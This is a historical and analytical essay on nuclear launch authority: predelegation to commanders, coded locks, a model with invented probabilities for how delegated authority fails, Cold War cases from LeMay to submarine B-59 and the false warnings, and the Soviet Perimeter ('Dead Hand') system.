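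In 1992 a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. Large parts of its report are still secret. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the report was written when the threat of a massive surprise attack had "virtually disappeared". The commission considered coded locks for weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a weapon after launch. Such a device might have let a president who regained contact stop missiles that a delegate had already fired. Little is public about what the commission recommended on these devices or what became of the idea.

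Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered the services to install the locks, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) called for coded control devices on all nuclear systems, including submarines, by 1997. The Navy fitted its missile submarines in the summer of 1997, and according to Lyman the new system took full effect on 1 October.

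Lyman calls the submarine system "use control" rather than a permissive action link (PAL) because it secures one essential part of the launch system instead of locking each missile. The crew keeps that part in a safe that it cannot open until a launch order supplies the means. The designers had to avoid delaying a launch, lengthening the launch order or making the missiles less reliable, and they could not alter equipment shared with British submarines.

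Lyman says the commission dismissed the fear of a rogue crew as fallacious, and he gives two other reasons for the change. First, with the Cold War over, the commission would accept a force that stood "a little further back in the fox-hole". Second, the additional code would give a captain more confidence that an order was genuine, since separate organisations produce the two codes and send them by separate routes. That confidence matters because a crew that doubts a real order is a failure on the "always" side. However, Lyman was defending a force whose earlier position had lost, and the report is secret, so it is hard to check how the commission weighed the danger of a rogue crew.

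The timing suggests that fear of a surprise attack was the main obstacle. Knight-Boyle finds that the last formal predelegation, NORAD's authority to use low-yield weapons in air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. If so, submarine crews kept the physical ability to launch for about five years after the last known predelegation ended.

### Who holds the codes

Suppose a commander with predelegated authority sends a launch order. The crew finds that the format is right, the authentication code matches and the unlock code works. These checks show that the sender has the codes, but not that the president is out of reach or that an enemy has attacked, which are the conditions for using the predelegated authority. The commander could therefore order a launch when those conditions aren't met, a risk that Feaver and Geers see in any delegate. Adding another code would not remove this risk, because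 the commander would have to hold that one too.

A crew has one check that does not depend on codes. Lyman writes that before 1997, a submarine's officers also considered whether a message made sense in the circumstances. An order to destroy the Soviet Union in a calm period might have made them hesitate. In a crisis, when a commander would be most likely to misjudge an attack, the same order would have seemed plausible.

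The choice of who holds the unlock codes therefore largely determines whether predelegation can work.

| Unlock codes | If an attack kills the president | Who could launch without authority | Effect on a standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the president only | No launch until a successor obtains them | No military officer | The delegate cannot act on it |
| Also with a few commanders | Any surviving holder can order retaliation | A holder, or staff with access to his codes | The delegate can act on it |
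| No lock | Any crew with working weapons can fire | Crews acting together, or whoever seizes a weapon | The delegate can act on it, but crews can also act without him |

The first arrangement protects best against a rogue general, but it also gives an enemy the strongest reason to kill the president. American practice is closer to the second. Knight-Boyle explains that the Pentagon's command centre generates the launch order on the president's instructions. Airborne command posts can take over if the centres on the ground are destroyed, and one type of aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles itself. These backups would be little use without access to the codes. The president may have sole authority, but a few military headquarters need the means to launch if the system is to survive an attack on Washington.

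General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, told Congress that he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. General Horace Wade, who had served under him, later said he used to worry that Power controlled so many weapons and could launch them under certain conditions.

A government could extend the two-person rule to commanders by splitting the codes between two of them. This would stop a single rogue general, but retaliation would then require both commanders to survive and reach each other after communications had already failed. Giving copies to several pairs would make retaliation more likely, but it would also increase the number of people who could conspire or make the same mistake.

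Another option, which Wiesner described, is to keep the codes with top leaders in peacetime and give them to commanders in a crisis. This shortens the time in which commanders could misuse them, but it fails against a surprise attack and carries the dangers of any handover in a crisis.

Locks greatly reduced the risk of unauthorized use that worried Kennedy. An ally who seized an American bomb, or a missile crew acting alone, would need a code that somebody else held. While communications work, locks do little to hinder an authorized launch, because the code can travel with the order. For a country that fears decapitation, locks reduced the number of people it had to trust from thousands of crew members to the staff of a few headquarters, but the country could not trust the president alone with the codes without giving up assured retaliation.

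Locks and codes also made it harder to see who actually held power. Historians can read most of Eisenhower's general instructions, but the custody of codes is secret and can change without a new presidential order. If Blair is right, McNamara ran the Pentagon for seven years believing that locks secured the Minuteman force, and did not learn until 2004 how SAC had set them.

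## How often delegated authority could fail, and how often it did

A government that predelegates must choose how many people will hold launch authority. Each additional holder raises both the chance that someone survives to order retaliation and the chance that someone launches when they shouldn't. Nobody has measured either probability, but we can use a small model to see how they trade off and which assumption matters most.

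### A model with invented inputs

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose seven commanders hold the authority, the highest number Feaver and Geers report for the Cold War, and each has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack. If their chances are independent, the probability that all seven die is 0.5^7, or 1 in 128, so the probability that at least one survives is about 99.2%.

Suppose also that each commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing his authority in any year, through malice, madness or an honest mistake. The chance that at least one of the seven does so is 1 − 0.999^7, or about 0.7%, each year. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.999^70, or about 6.8%.

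Each additional commander with launch authority adds about as much risk of misuse as the first, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Going from one commander to three raises the chance that at least one survives from 50% to 87.5%, while going from six to seven raises it by less than one percentage point.

Now suppose each commander needs the consent of a second person, who is available 90% of the time after an attack. Each commander can then retaliate with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the chance that at least one of the seven can is 1 − 0.55^7, or about 98.5%. If the second person wrongly consents 1% of the time, independently of the commander's errors, the annual chance of misuse falls a hundredfold, to about 0.007%.

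| Holders | Someone can retaliate (acting alone) | Misuse per year (acting alone) | Someone can retaliate (with consent) | Misuse per year (with consent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 45% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.3% | 83.4% | 0.003% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.007% |
| 14 | 99.99% | 1.4% | 99.98% | 0.014% |

On these numbers, the always/never dilemma almost disappears. Fourteen commanders who each need consent do better on both "always" and "never" than seven who can act alone. A government could apparently get as close to "always" as it wanted while giving up very little of "never".

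That result assumes that the officers decide independently. President Johnson made the same claim about launch crews when he reassured voters in a 1964 speech, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (1975): "Two or more men must independently decide the order has been given". But two officers in one headquarters see the same screens and have had the same training, so a false warning that convinces the first will probably convince the second.

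Suppose that once a century, on average, a false warning reaches all seven headquarters while they are out of touch with Washington. Suppose each commander and his second have a 10% chance of both believing it. The chance that at least one pair fires is then 1 − 0.9^7, about 52%. Averaged over the century, that adds about 0.5% a year, some 75 times the 0.007% that the model gave before. Most of the protection has gone. The second person still stops a commander who has lost his mind, but he does little about a mistake that both of them share. (Copies of one computer program would share mistakes even more completely.)

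Extra holders also make a shared false warning more dangerous, because the pair that is easiest to convince decides the outcome.

The survival figure has a similar weakness, because an enemy who knows who the seven commanders are will aim at all of them. If there is a 10% chance that the attack destroys every headquarters at once, the chance that at least one commander survives falls from 99.2% to about 89%. Adding an eighth headquarters would not raise it much, since the enemy would target that one too.

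The model leaves out deterrence, the main reason for predelegating, and how often the authority would be needed. If the chance of a decapitation attack is 0.1% a year, seven commanders acting alone are about seven times as likely to misuse their authority in a given year as to need it. A government could still accept that risk if it believed predelegation kept the chance of attack so low.

### LeMay, Power and Norstad

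General Curtis LeMay's remark about hitting the Russians before they took off is the best-known sign that an American commander might exceed his authority. He made it to Robert Sprague, an industrialist who had pressed for nuclear air defence and who by 1957 was leading the Gaither committee. The committee began as a study of civil defence for Eisenhower and later examined whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack.

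Sprague described the meeting almost thirty years later, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986). In mid-September 1957 he visited Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha and studied a map showing how long each base had taken to get its planes into the air in a recent exercise. He concluded that if the first warning was Soviet bombers crossing the radar line in Canada, no SAC plane would take off in time.

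LeMay was unconcerned. He took Sprague to a nearby room where messages were arriving from SAC planes flying around the Soviet Union, and in some cases over it. He said he would know from this intelligence if the Russians were massing their bombers, and would then attack first. Sprague objected that this was not national policy. LeMay agreed, and added, "but it's my policy".

Jerome Wiesner, who later advised Kennedy on locks for nuclear weapons, was also on the committee and remembered a different answer. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, he recalled LeMay saying that his job was to make it possible for the president to change his policy. In Wiesner's version, the president would still decide. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room. Wiesner admitted he wouldn't swear on a Bible to the words.

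Sprague is the better witness if he was alone with LeMay, but his memory was not always reliable. He recalled that within a week of his report a third of SAC's bombers were in the air around the clock. SAC did not have a third of its bombers on alert until 1960, and it kept them on the ground. LeMay had handed SAC over to General Thomas Power at the end of June 1957, so unless Sprague misdated the visit, LeMay no longer commanded the force whose policy he was describing.

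*Winning armageddon*, a history of LeMay's years at SAC, presents him as favoring a first strike, but only once it was clear that the enemy was preparing to attack. Both recollections fit that view, but they differ over who would decide that it was time to strike.

In both versions, LeMay would have been acting without any authority, because the detailed instructions for retaliation did not exist in September 1957. Better-written instructions can't restrain an officer who knows the policy and rejects it. To stop him, a government needs locks on the weapons or subordinates who refuse his orders.

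Sprague's reaction is almost as worrying as LeMay's remark. He was amazed but also relieved, because he feared for a country whose bombers could not survive an attack. He thought a general who breaks policy and wins is a hero, and by his own account he told nobody what LeMay had said. On 7 November he spent fifteen minutes in the Oval Office explaining to Eisenhower and the service chiefs that SAC could not retaliate after a surprise attack, but he evidently did not mention what LeMay proposed to do about it. Sprague was, in effect, the second person in the model, and his judgment was not independent because he shared LeMay's fear.

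Power's claim to "conditional authority" is less alarming, since Eisenhower's instructions gave the head of SAC that authority. His conduct during the Cuban missile crisis is more informative. On 24 October 1962, with SAC at its highest alert of the Cold War, he addressed his bases by radio in uncoded speech that Soviet listeners could pick up. Raymond Garthoff, then a State Department official, later wrote that neither the president nor the secretary of defense had authorised this or knew of it.

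Power's motive is uncertain. The message told crews to use calm judgment and to call headquarters if they were unsure and had time, which does not sound like a threat. But his superiors were trying to control every signal that reached Moscow, and they had ordered the alert without telling him how to announce it. He made that decision himself, much as General Partridge had used his own judgment when he ignored an unclear order about publicity.

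During the crisis, General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Europe, received prior authority that is harder to judge because Feaver and Geers do not give its terms. Norstad also headed the American forces in Europe, so Eisenhower's instructions already gave him authority if time ran out or communications failed. The 1962 grant may have repeated that permission, or it may have removed those conditions, which would have been a much bigger step.

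Two other records suggest caution about the broader reading. A NATO defence plan published by the National Security Archive provides for nuclear weapons when the NATO commander authorises them, "assuming US Presidential release". Papers at the JFK Library show that in January 1962 McGeorge Bundy was asking the State Department and the Pentagon to assess Norstad's views on how to control nuclear use, which Kennedy himself had requested. A president questioning the existing procedures in January would have been unlikely to hand over unconditional authority in October, though the crisis could have changed his mind.

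Norstad used the discretion he certainly had to reduce the danger, nearly the opposite of what the other commander did with his that week. When Washington raised the worldwide alert, Norstad consulted the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and chose not to put NATO forces at the same alert level because he did not want to provoke Moscow.

### Pliyev's orders in Cuba

Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports general agreement that October 1962 was the closest the world came to nuclear war. Part of the danger came from weapons Washington did not know about. Besides the medium-range missiles that caused the crisis, the Soviet force in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, including Luna rockets and FKR-1 cruise missiles. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, think an American landing would most likely have met a nuclear response.

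American analysts spotted Luna launchers in photographs of Cuba on 25 October 1962. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, American policymakers learned only in 1992 that the nuclear warheads had also been in Cuba. Kennedy could therefore have ordered an invasion without knowing what it might set off. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls this kind of mistake inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but crosses an adversary's red line without knowing it. Because the warheads were secret, the short-range weapons also could not deter the invasion they were there to defeat.

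General Issa Pliyev commanded the roughly 42,000 Soviet troops on the island. In September 1962 the Soviet General Staff drafted an order that would have let him use the Lunas on his own authority if American forces were landing and he could not reach the defence ministry in Moscow. These conditions closely resembled those Eisenhower had set. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed the order.

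Historians still dispute whether Pliyev had the permission anyway. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, told a conference in Havana in 1992 that Khrushchev had given it to Pliyev orally in the summer of 1962. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet military, argued the following year that Pliyev held no such authority during the crisis. The unsigned draft does not settle the matter. The minister might have left it unsigned because he disagreed, or because Khrushchev had already given the permission orally.

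The later orders are clearer. On 22 October, as the Soviet leadership waited for Kennedy's televised speech, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October a second telegram categorically forbade him to use nuclear weapons, whether delivered by missile, cruise missile, Luna or aircraft, without Moscow's approval. Any authority Pliyev had to use nuclear weapons in the summer had therefore ended by 22 October.

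Moscow withdrew the authority to use the nuclear weapons but left them on the island. The warheads had no coded locks. A special unit guarded them separately from the launchers, which gave some protection until a commander brought the two together. Michael Dobbs writes in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that on the night of 26 October Soviet crews moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles to within range of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. If an invasion had begun and communication with Moscow had failed, the prohibition would have held only if Pliyev and his officers had chosen to die rather than use the weapons.

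An event the next day suggests how they might have chosen. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane was about to leave Cuban airspace after photographing Soviet positions. Pliyev had reserved the decision to fire on American aircraft for himself. When his deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, could not find him, Grechko and another general, Leonid Garbuz, decided to fire. Their missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Malinovsky reprimanded them mildly, saying only that they had been too hasty.

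The subordinates could not reach their superior, the target was escaping, and they believed he would have agreed to fire, so they fired without permission during the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The weapon was conventional, but governments write delegations for situations much like this.

### Submarine B-59

On the same day, American destroyers were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba, unaware that it carried one nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals a few days earlier, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. The air on board was foul and very hot, the batteries were running down, and the crew had lost regular contact with Moscow.

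The famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on the submarine B-59. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard, and he and the political officer helped calm Savitsky. The submarine then surfaced.

Orlov's story rests mainly on his own memory, decades after the event. Other officers from the four submarines that sailed to Cuba doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. Arkhipov gave a different account in 1997. In his version, the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Savitsky could have mistaken this for an attack and ordered an emergency dive, and once underwater he might have used his weapons.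 Arkhipov saw that the planes were firing past the submarine, not at it.

Both accounts describe an exhausted captain, out of contact with his superiors, who mistook harassment for war, but they differ on how far the mistake went.

The captain's authority is also uncertain. The submariners whose recollections Svetlana Savranskaya collected in a 2005 article remembered their instructions differently. Formally, a captain needed an order from Moscow to fire the nuclear torpedo. Some officers remembered a senior admiral telling them before departure that they could use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. If so, the captains had a spoken delegation that contradicted their written orders. There is little evidence for the formal rule, described in popular retellings, that three officers on B-59 had to agree unanimously.

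Arkhipov did what the second person in the model is supposed to do. He breathed the same air and heard the same explosions as Savitsky, so his information was hardly independent, but he seems to have judged it differently. He was on board because the brigade's staff happened to travel on that submarine. The captain of another submarine might have had nobody of equal rank to argue with him.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1983

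At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had somehow entered the live warning system. All the displays drew on the same computers, so an officer who telephoned another headquarters to compare screens would have heard about the same attack and learned nothing about whether it was real.

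Officers responded to the warning by sending up interceptors and the aircraft meant to serve as the president's airborne command post, though without the president aboard. Meanwhile, NORAD staff checked data directly from the satellites and radars that feed the computers. None had detected a launch, and within minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack. A 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm of June 1980, seven months later.

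The Soviet false warning came at a worse time, in September 1983, when US-Soviet relations were very poor. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month. Just after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

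Petrov later gave several reasons. He did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the warning system because it was new. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. He also admitted that he had not been certain. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unlucky angle to the satellite.

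Petrov's job was to judge warnings before they went up the chain of command, and he kept a false report from triggering a decision that leaders would have had only minutes to make. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong, because he had no authority to launch anything and the officers above him would have looked for confirmation from the radars.

In both cases the people on duty could check the warning against a separate source of information. The predelegated authority was for an emergency in which many such sources would have failed. A commander cut off from Washington might also have lost his line to NORAD, and he could not then have taken silence from the radars as a sign of safety, because an attack could have destroyed them. The false warnings are therefore good evidence of how the warning system worked on an ordinary night, but weaker evidence of how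 a commander acting alone would have behaved.

They also bear on one of the model's inputs, the frequency of persuasive false warnings. The known false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 and at Petrov's centre in 1983 all came within four years, so such warnings were more frequent than once a century. None coincided with a breakdown in communications. That coincidence would be rare if the two were unrelated, but a fault in a shared computer or a large power failure could cause both.

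### Luck, learning and safeguards

Scott Sagan wrote *The Limits of Safety* to explain why such near-accidents kept happening in organisations that worked hard to prevent them. He compared two schools of thought. The first, high reliability theory, grew out of studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its supporters argue that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without failure if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes.

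The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In his normal accidents theory, he argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly connected that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Serious accidents in these systems are rare but, over a long enough time, unavoidable. Sagan treated American nuclear weapons as a hard test for the theory because their record looked so good from outside, but after studying the archives he agreed with Perrow.

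He argues that backups can create new dangers. From the early 1960s SAC kept a B-52 bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been, SAC would have lost the radar and the bomber at the same moment, and its sensors would have registered a nuclear blast at Thule, which would have looked much like the attack the bomber was there to confirm or rule out.

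One rule let the Atlantic commander treat silence as evidence of an attack, but Sagan's case shows how an accident could have caused both the silence and an explosion to explain it.

Sagan also doubted that the commands learned enough from their mistakes. On the morning of 28 October 1962, as the Cuban crisis was ending, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. The operators had been running a test tape of a simulated attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and the combination confused them. In 1979, test data entered the live system again. Units had reasons not to report such errors, since an honest report could damage a career, and the secrecy around nuclear operations made the errors easy to conceal.

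He insists, in the passage that Milan reproduces, that the problems came from the "inherent limits of organizational safety" and not from incompetent officers. A government therefore cannot fix them by appointing better people.

The opposing case begins with the observation by Horowitz and his co-authors that there are no known accidental wars between states, and that accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. They add that nuclear-armed states have spent vast sums on preventing accidental war. On this view, a false warning that somebody catches is a success for the safeguards.

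Both sides can explain a string of near-accidents with no disaster, so it is more useful to ask what stopped each one than to count them. In 1979, a check that NORAD had designed for the purpose worked as intended. In 1983, the ground radars were also a designed check, but Petrov reported a false alarm before they could confirm it. On B-59, an officer aboard as a passenger intervened. At Thule, mostly chance prevented a nuclear explosion beside the radar, though the bombs' design also made one unlikely.

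The safeguards were most effective when the organisation had foreseen the failure and communications were working. When a commander was alone in a new situation, the outcome depended much more on personality and luck. Predelegation is meant for commanders in that situation, so Sagan's account fits it better than the optimistic one, even if the optimists are right about the warning system as a whole.

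### What the absence of misuse proves

No American commander is known to have used a nuclear weapon under predelegated authority, properly or improperly. If seven commanders held that authority from 1959, when Eisenhower's instructions took shape, to 1976, when Washington reportedly planned to revoke some of it, the total would be 119 commander-years (7 × 17). Seven was the maximum, so the true total may be lower.

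Zero misuses in 119 commander-years is compatible with a fairly high rate of misuse. If p is the annual chance that one commander misuses the authority, the chance of no misuse in 119 commander-years is (1 − p)^119. This equals 5% when p is about 2.5%, which is the 95% upper bound on the annual rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

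If each of seven commanders has a 2.5% chance of misusing his authority in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 16% a year, or roughly one misuse every six years. Almost nobody believes the real rate was that high, but that judgment rests on what is known about the officers and their training, because the count alone is not enough to rule it out.

The record also provides little basis for choosing between more plausible rates. If each commander had the 0.1% annual risk in the model, the chance of a clean record over 119 commander-years would be 89%. If the risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 30%, so the record favours the lower rate by only about three to one. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, seven commanders would have to hold the authority without incident for almost 430 years.

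The Wilson Center's account suggests that air defence officers below the senior commanders had similar permission. If so, they would add many holder-years without a failure, but this would mostly be evidence about air defence, where the weapons and the temptations were different.

Outsiders may also not know about every failure. In 1975, when Congress asked who could order the use of nuclear weapons, the Congressional Research Service could not find out whether any president had delegated the authority. The Pentagon replied that only the president could authorise nuclear use and that the details were highly classified. President Ford had signed emergency instructions the year before. If Congress could not learn that the permission existed, it could hardly have learned of a commander who began to act on it and was talked out of it. A nuclear explosion would have been impossible to hide, so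 the clean record is reliable evidence that no unauthorised explosion occurred, but much weaker evidence that no one came close to misusing the authority.

The count is also biased against the worst cases, because few historians would have survived a full-scale nuclear war set off by a commander's mistake. Anyone able to look back on the Cold War would find that it did not end that way, however likely such a war had been.

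The largest gap in this evidence is that the situation the rule was written for never arose. The Joint Chiefs' order to SAC, which the State Department has published, described the authority as an emergency measure for when an attack had disrupted communications. The 119 commander-years provide some evidence about whether generals would abuse the authority on ordinary days, but none about whether a general who had lost contact with Washington, and believed it might have been destroyed, would judge the attack correctly and stay within his limits.

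Judgments about how often delegated authority fails have to rest on partial cases. Two such cases occurred on the same day during the Cuban missile crisis. The generals who could not find Pliyev fired, but the officers of B-59 did not.

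## Perimeter: the Soviet mix of sensors and duty officers

Soviet leaders also feared an attack that would kill them before they could retaliate, but did not want to give their generals standing permission to launch. Blair (2014) calls predelegation "anathema" to a political culture of centralised control. Even in Cuba in 1962, Moscow withdrew whatever nuclear authority its commander held.

The Soviet Union instead built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It let a few duty officers in a bunker order retaliation, but only if the leadership had first activated the system, nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, and the bunker had lost contact with Moscow. Strictly, the name Perimeter refers only to the rockets that broadcast launch orders, but most writers use it for the whole system.

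### Why the Soviet Union needed it

Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces the system to a dispute among missile designers in the late 1960s. A government commission settled it by recommending "retaliation after a ride-out", in which the Soviet Union would put its missiles in hardened silos, absorb an American attack and fire whatever survived. Planners rejected launch on warning, partly because Soviet radars would detect incoming missiles too late.

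This strategy relied less on the warning system than on command. Somebody had to be alive to order the launch, and the order had to reach the silos through whatever cables and radio links survived the attack. According to Missilery.info, a website on missile history, a decree of 30 August 1974 assigned the Yuzhnoye design bureau to develop a rocket that would carry a powerful radio transmitter and broadcast the launch order in flight. The Russian news outlet RBC (2026) reports that planners also worried about enemy jamming.

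Soviet fear of decapitation grew during Perimeter's development. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and President Carter's 1980 nuclear directive put more emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders and their command posts. The first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in late 1983. Soviet officials feared that these could hit Moscow in under ten minutes, though the US government said they lacked the range. The project was already nine years old, so the Pershings cannot explain why it began, but they did make it more likely that an attack would kill the leaders while they were still discussing the warning.

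### Who acts at each step

Much of what is publicly known about Perimeter comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a 2009 *Wired* article that drew on his account, and Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* lists the types of sensor. The following sequence combines these sources with Podvig's work.

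| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars report incoming missiles | Machines raise the alarm, and officers assess it |
| Activation | A "preliminary command" makes it possible to send launch orders | The top political and military leaders |
| Search for explosions | Sensors look for flashes, ground tremors and air pressure | Machines |
| Test of links | The system checks for contact with the General Staff, the top military command | Machines |
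| Decision | If there are explosions and no contact, authority passes to the bunker | Duty officers, in most accounts |
| Broadcast | Command rockets fly over the country and transmit the order | Machines, once the officers have acted |
| Launch | Surviving silo missiles fire | Machines, without the local crews |

The leaders exercise control when they activate the system. In peacetime the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order. To enable it, the leaders would hold a conference call, which experts believe must include the president (in Soviet times the general secretary), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from their briefcase terminals. Podvig stresses that this command does not itself launch missiles, so leaders might not hesitate very long over it. The command would also authorise at least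 one reserve command post to order a launch if the leadership was lost.

According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the activating message also contained part of the unlock codes that the General Staff kept from lower echelons. Moscow therefore passed down authority and capability together, and only when it believed an attack might be under way, whereas Eisenhower's commanders held their permission at all times. A Soviet duty officer who tried to launch without orders in peacetime would have had neither the authority nor the means.

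If an attack killed the leaders before they sent the preliminary command, the officers in the bunker would have had no permission to act. Missiles with very short flight times increased this risk. The leaders could reduce it by activating the system early in a crisis, but the system might then stay active for days.

Once Perimeter was activated, its sensors checked for nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system tested its links to the General Staff. If a link still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, because officials were presumably alive to give the order themselves. If no link worked, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker. According to the *Wired* account, this could be a minister sent there for the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. American presidents, by contrast, predelegated authority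 to a few named commanders they had reason to trust.

The Soviet Union tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984. By Blair's account, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station transmitted a launch order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test. In the Russian version that RBC repeats, the first rocket took off from near Polotsk in Belarus. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

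### How automatic it was

Blair's 1993 article described the smallest human role. He wrote that the apparatus itself formed the launch order after detecting explosions and a break in communications, and that a small team had to be present only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

According to Khodorkovsky's *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), Yarynich, who was Blair's source, later corrected this account. The command rockets and the missiles that received their signals worked without people, but officers in a protected command post decided whether to launch the command rockets. The journalist David Hoffman made the same distinction in *The Dead Hand* (2009), reporting that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it in favour of one with duty officers. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* similarly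 describes officers who start the launch when indicators for three conditions have all lit up.

These accounts are less independent than they look. Hoffman also interviewed Yarynich, who is therefore the main source for both the description of Perimeter as most automatic and the correction to it.

Separate evidence comes from a Soviet document in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in 1985 that a proposal for a fully automatic retaliatory system had received too little attention. The leadership would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the adversary it was on. When Podvig published the passage on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), he concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system and that Perimeter had no automatic response.

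Podvig has since changed his account of the equipment. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) writes that the system could already work automatically in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union did not operate it that way. Belyakov's memo is compatible with both versions. It shows that the leadership had not adopted automatic operation by the year Perimeter entered service, but it does not show whether the equipment could have worked without an officer.

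The best-supported conclusion is that a person made the final decision in Perimeter as the Soviet Union used it, and that full automation was at most an option that nobody switched on. Podvig says it is unknown how far the officers could decide for themselves once all the conditions were met.

### Whether it is still in service

General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. In November 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems however modern they were, according to The Moscow Times (2020). In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, invoked the Dead Hand in a warning to Russia's adversaries.

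The latest evidence concerns Object 1335, a command post inside a mountain in the northern Urals called Kosvinsky Kamen. Construction began in 1982 and was unfinished when Perimeter entered service. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), a joint investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Russian Dossier Center, drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents. The documents show that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

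Podvig replied on 30 September 2026 that Russia could not have reactivated the system because nobody had ever deactivated it. He accepts that the site has been significantly upgraded but sees no sign that the principles of Russian command have changed. He also rejects the idea that the work shows paranoia, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack. The purchases of cement and cable are good evidence of construction, but they don't show who decides whether to launch.

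Articles by Russian officers are more informative. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system*, a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter, returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He has written in a veterans' newspaper that Russia can now retaliate in "automated" and "automatic" modes. An officer still makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, the leaders would have to activate the system, but it could then launch without another human decision.

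Khalin is well placed to know what the equipment can do, but he was describing his own work and had reason to praise it. His statement concerns the system's capability, and there is no public evidence that Russia has chosen to run it in automatic mode.

### Whether it let leaders wait

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. He and another source, Zheleznyakov, say in the *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* that the Soviets built the system partly to deter themselves. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads" who might want to launch early in a crisis.

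Without such a system, a leader warned of incoming missiles must either launch on what may be a false alarm or risk dying before he can retaliate. Perimeter lets him send the preliminary command and wait to see whether any warheads explode. If they do, retaliation follows even if he is dead, but no missile leaves its silo on a false alarm.

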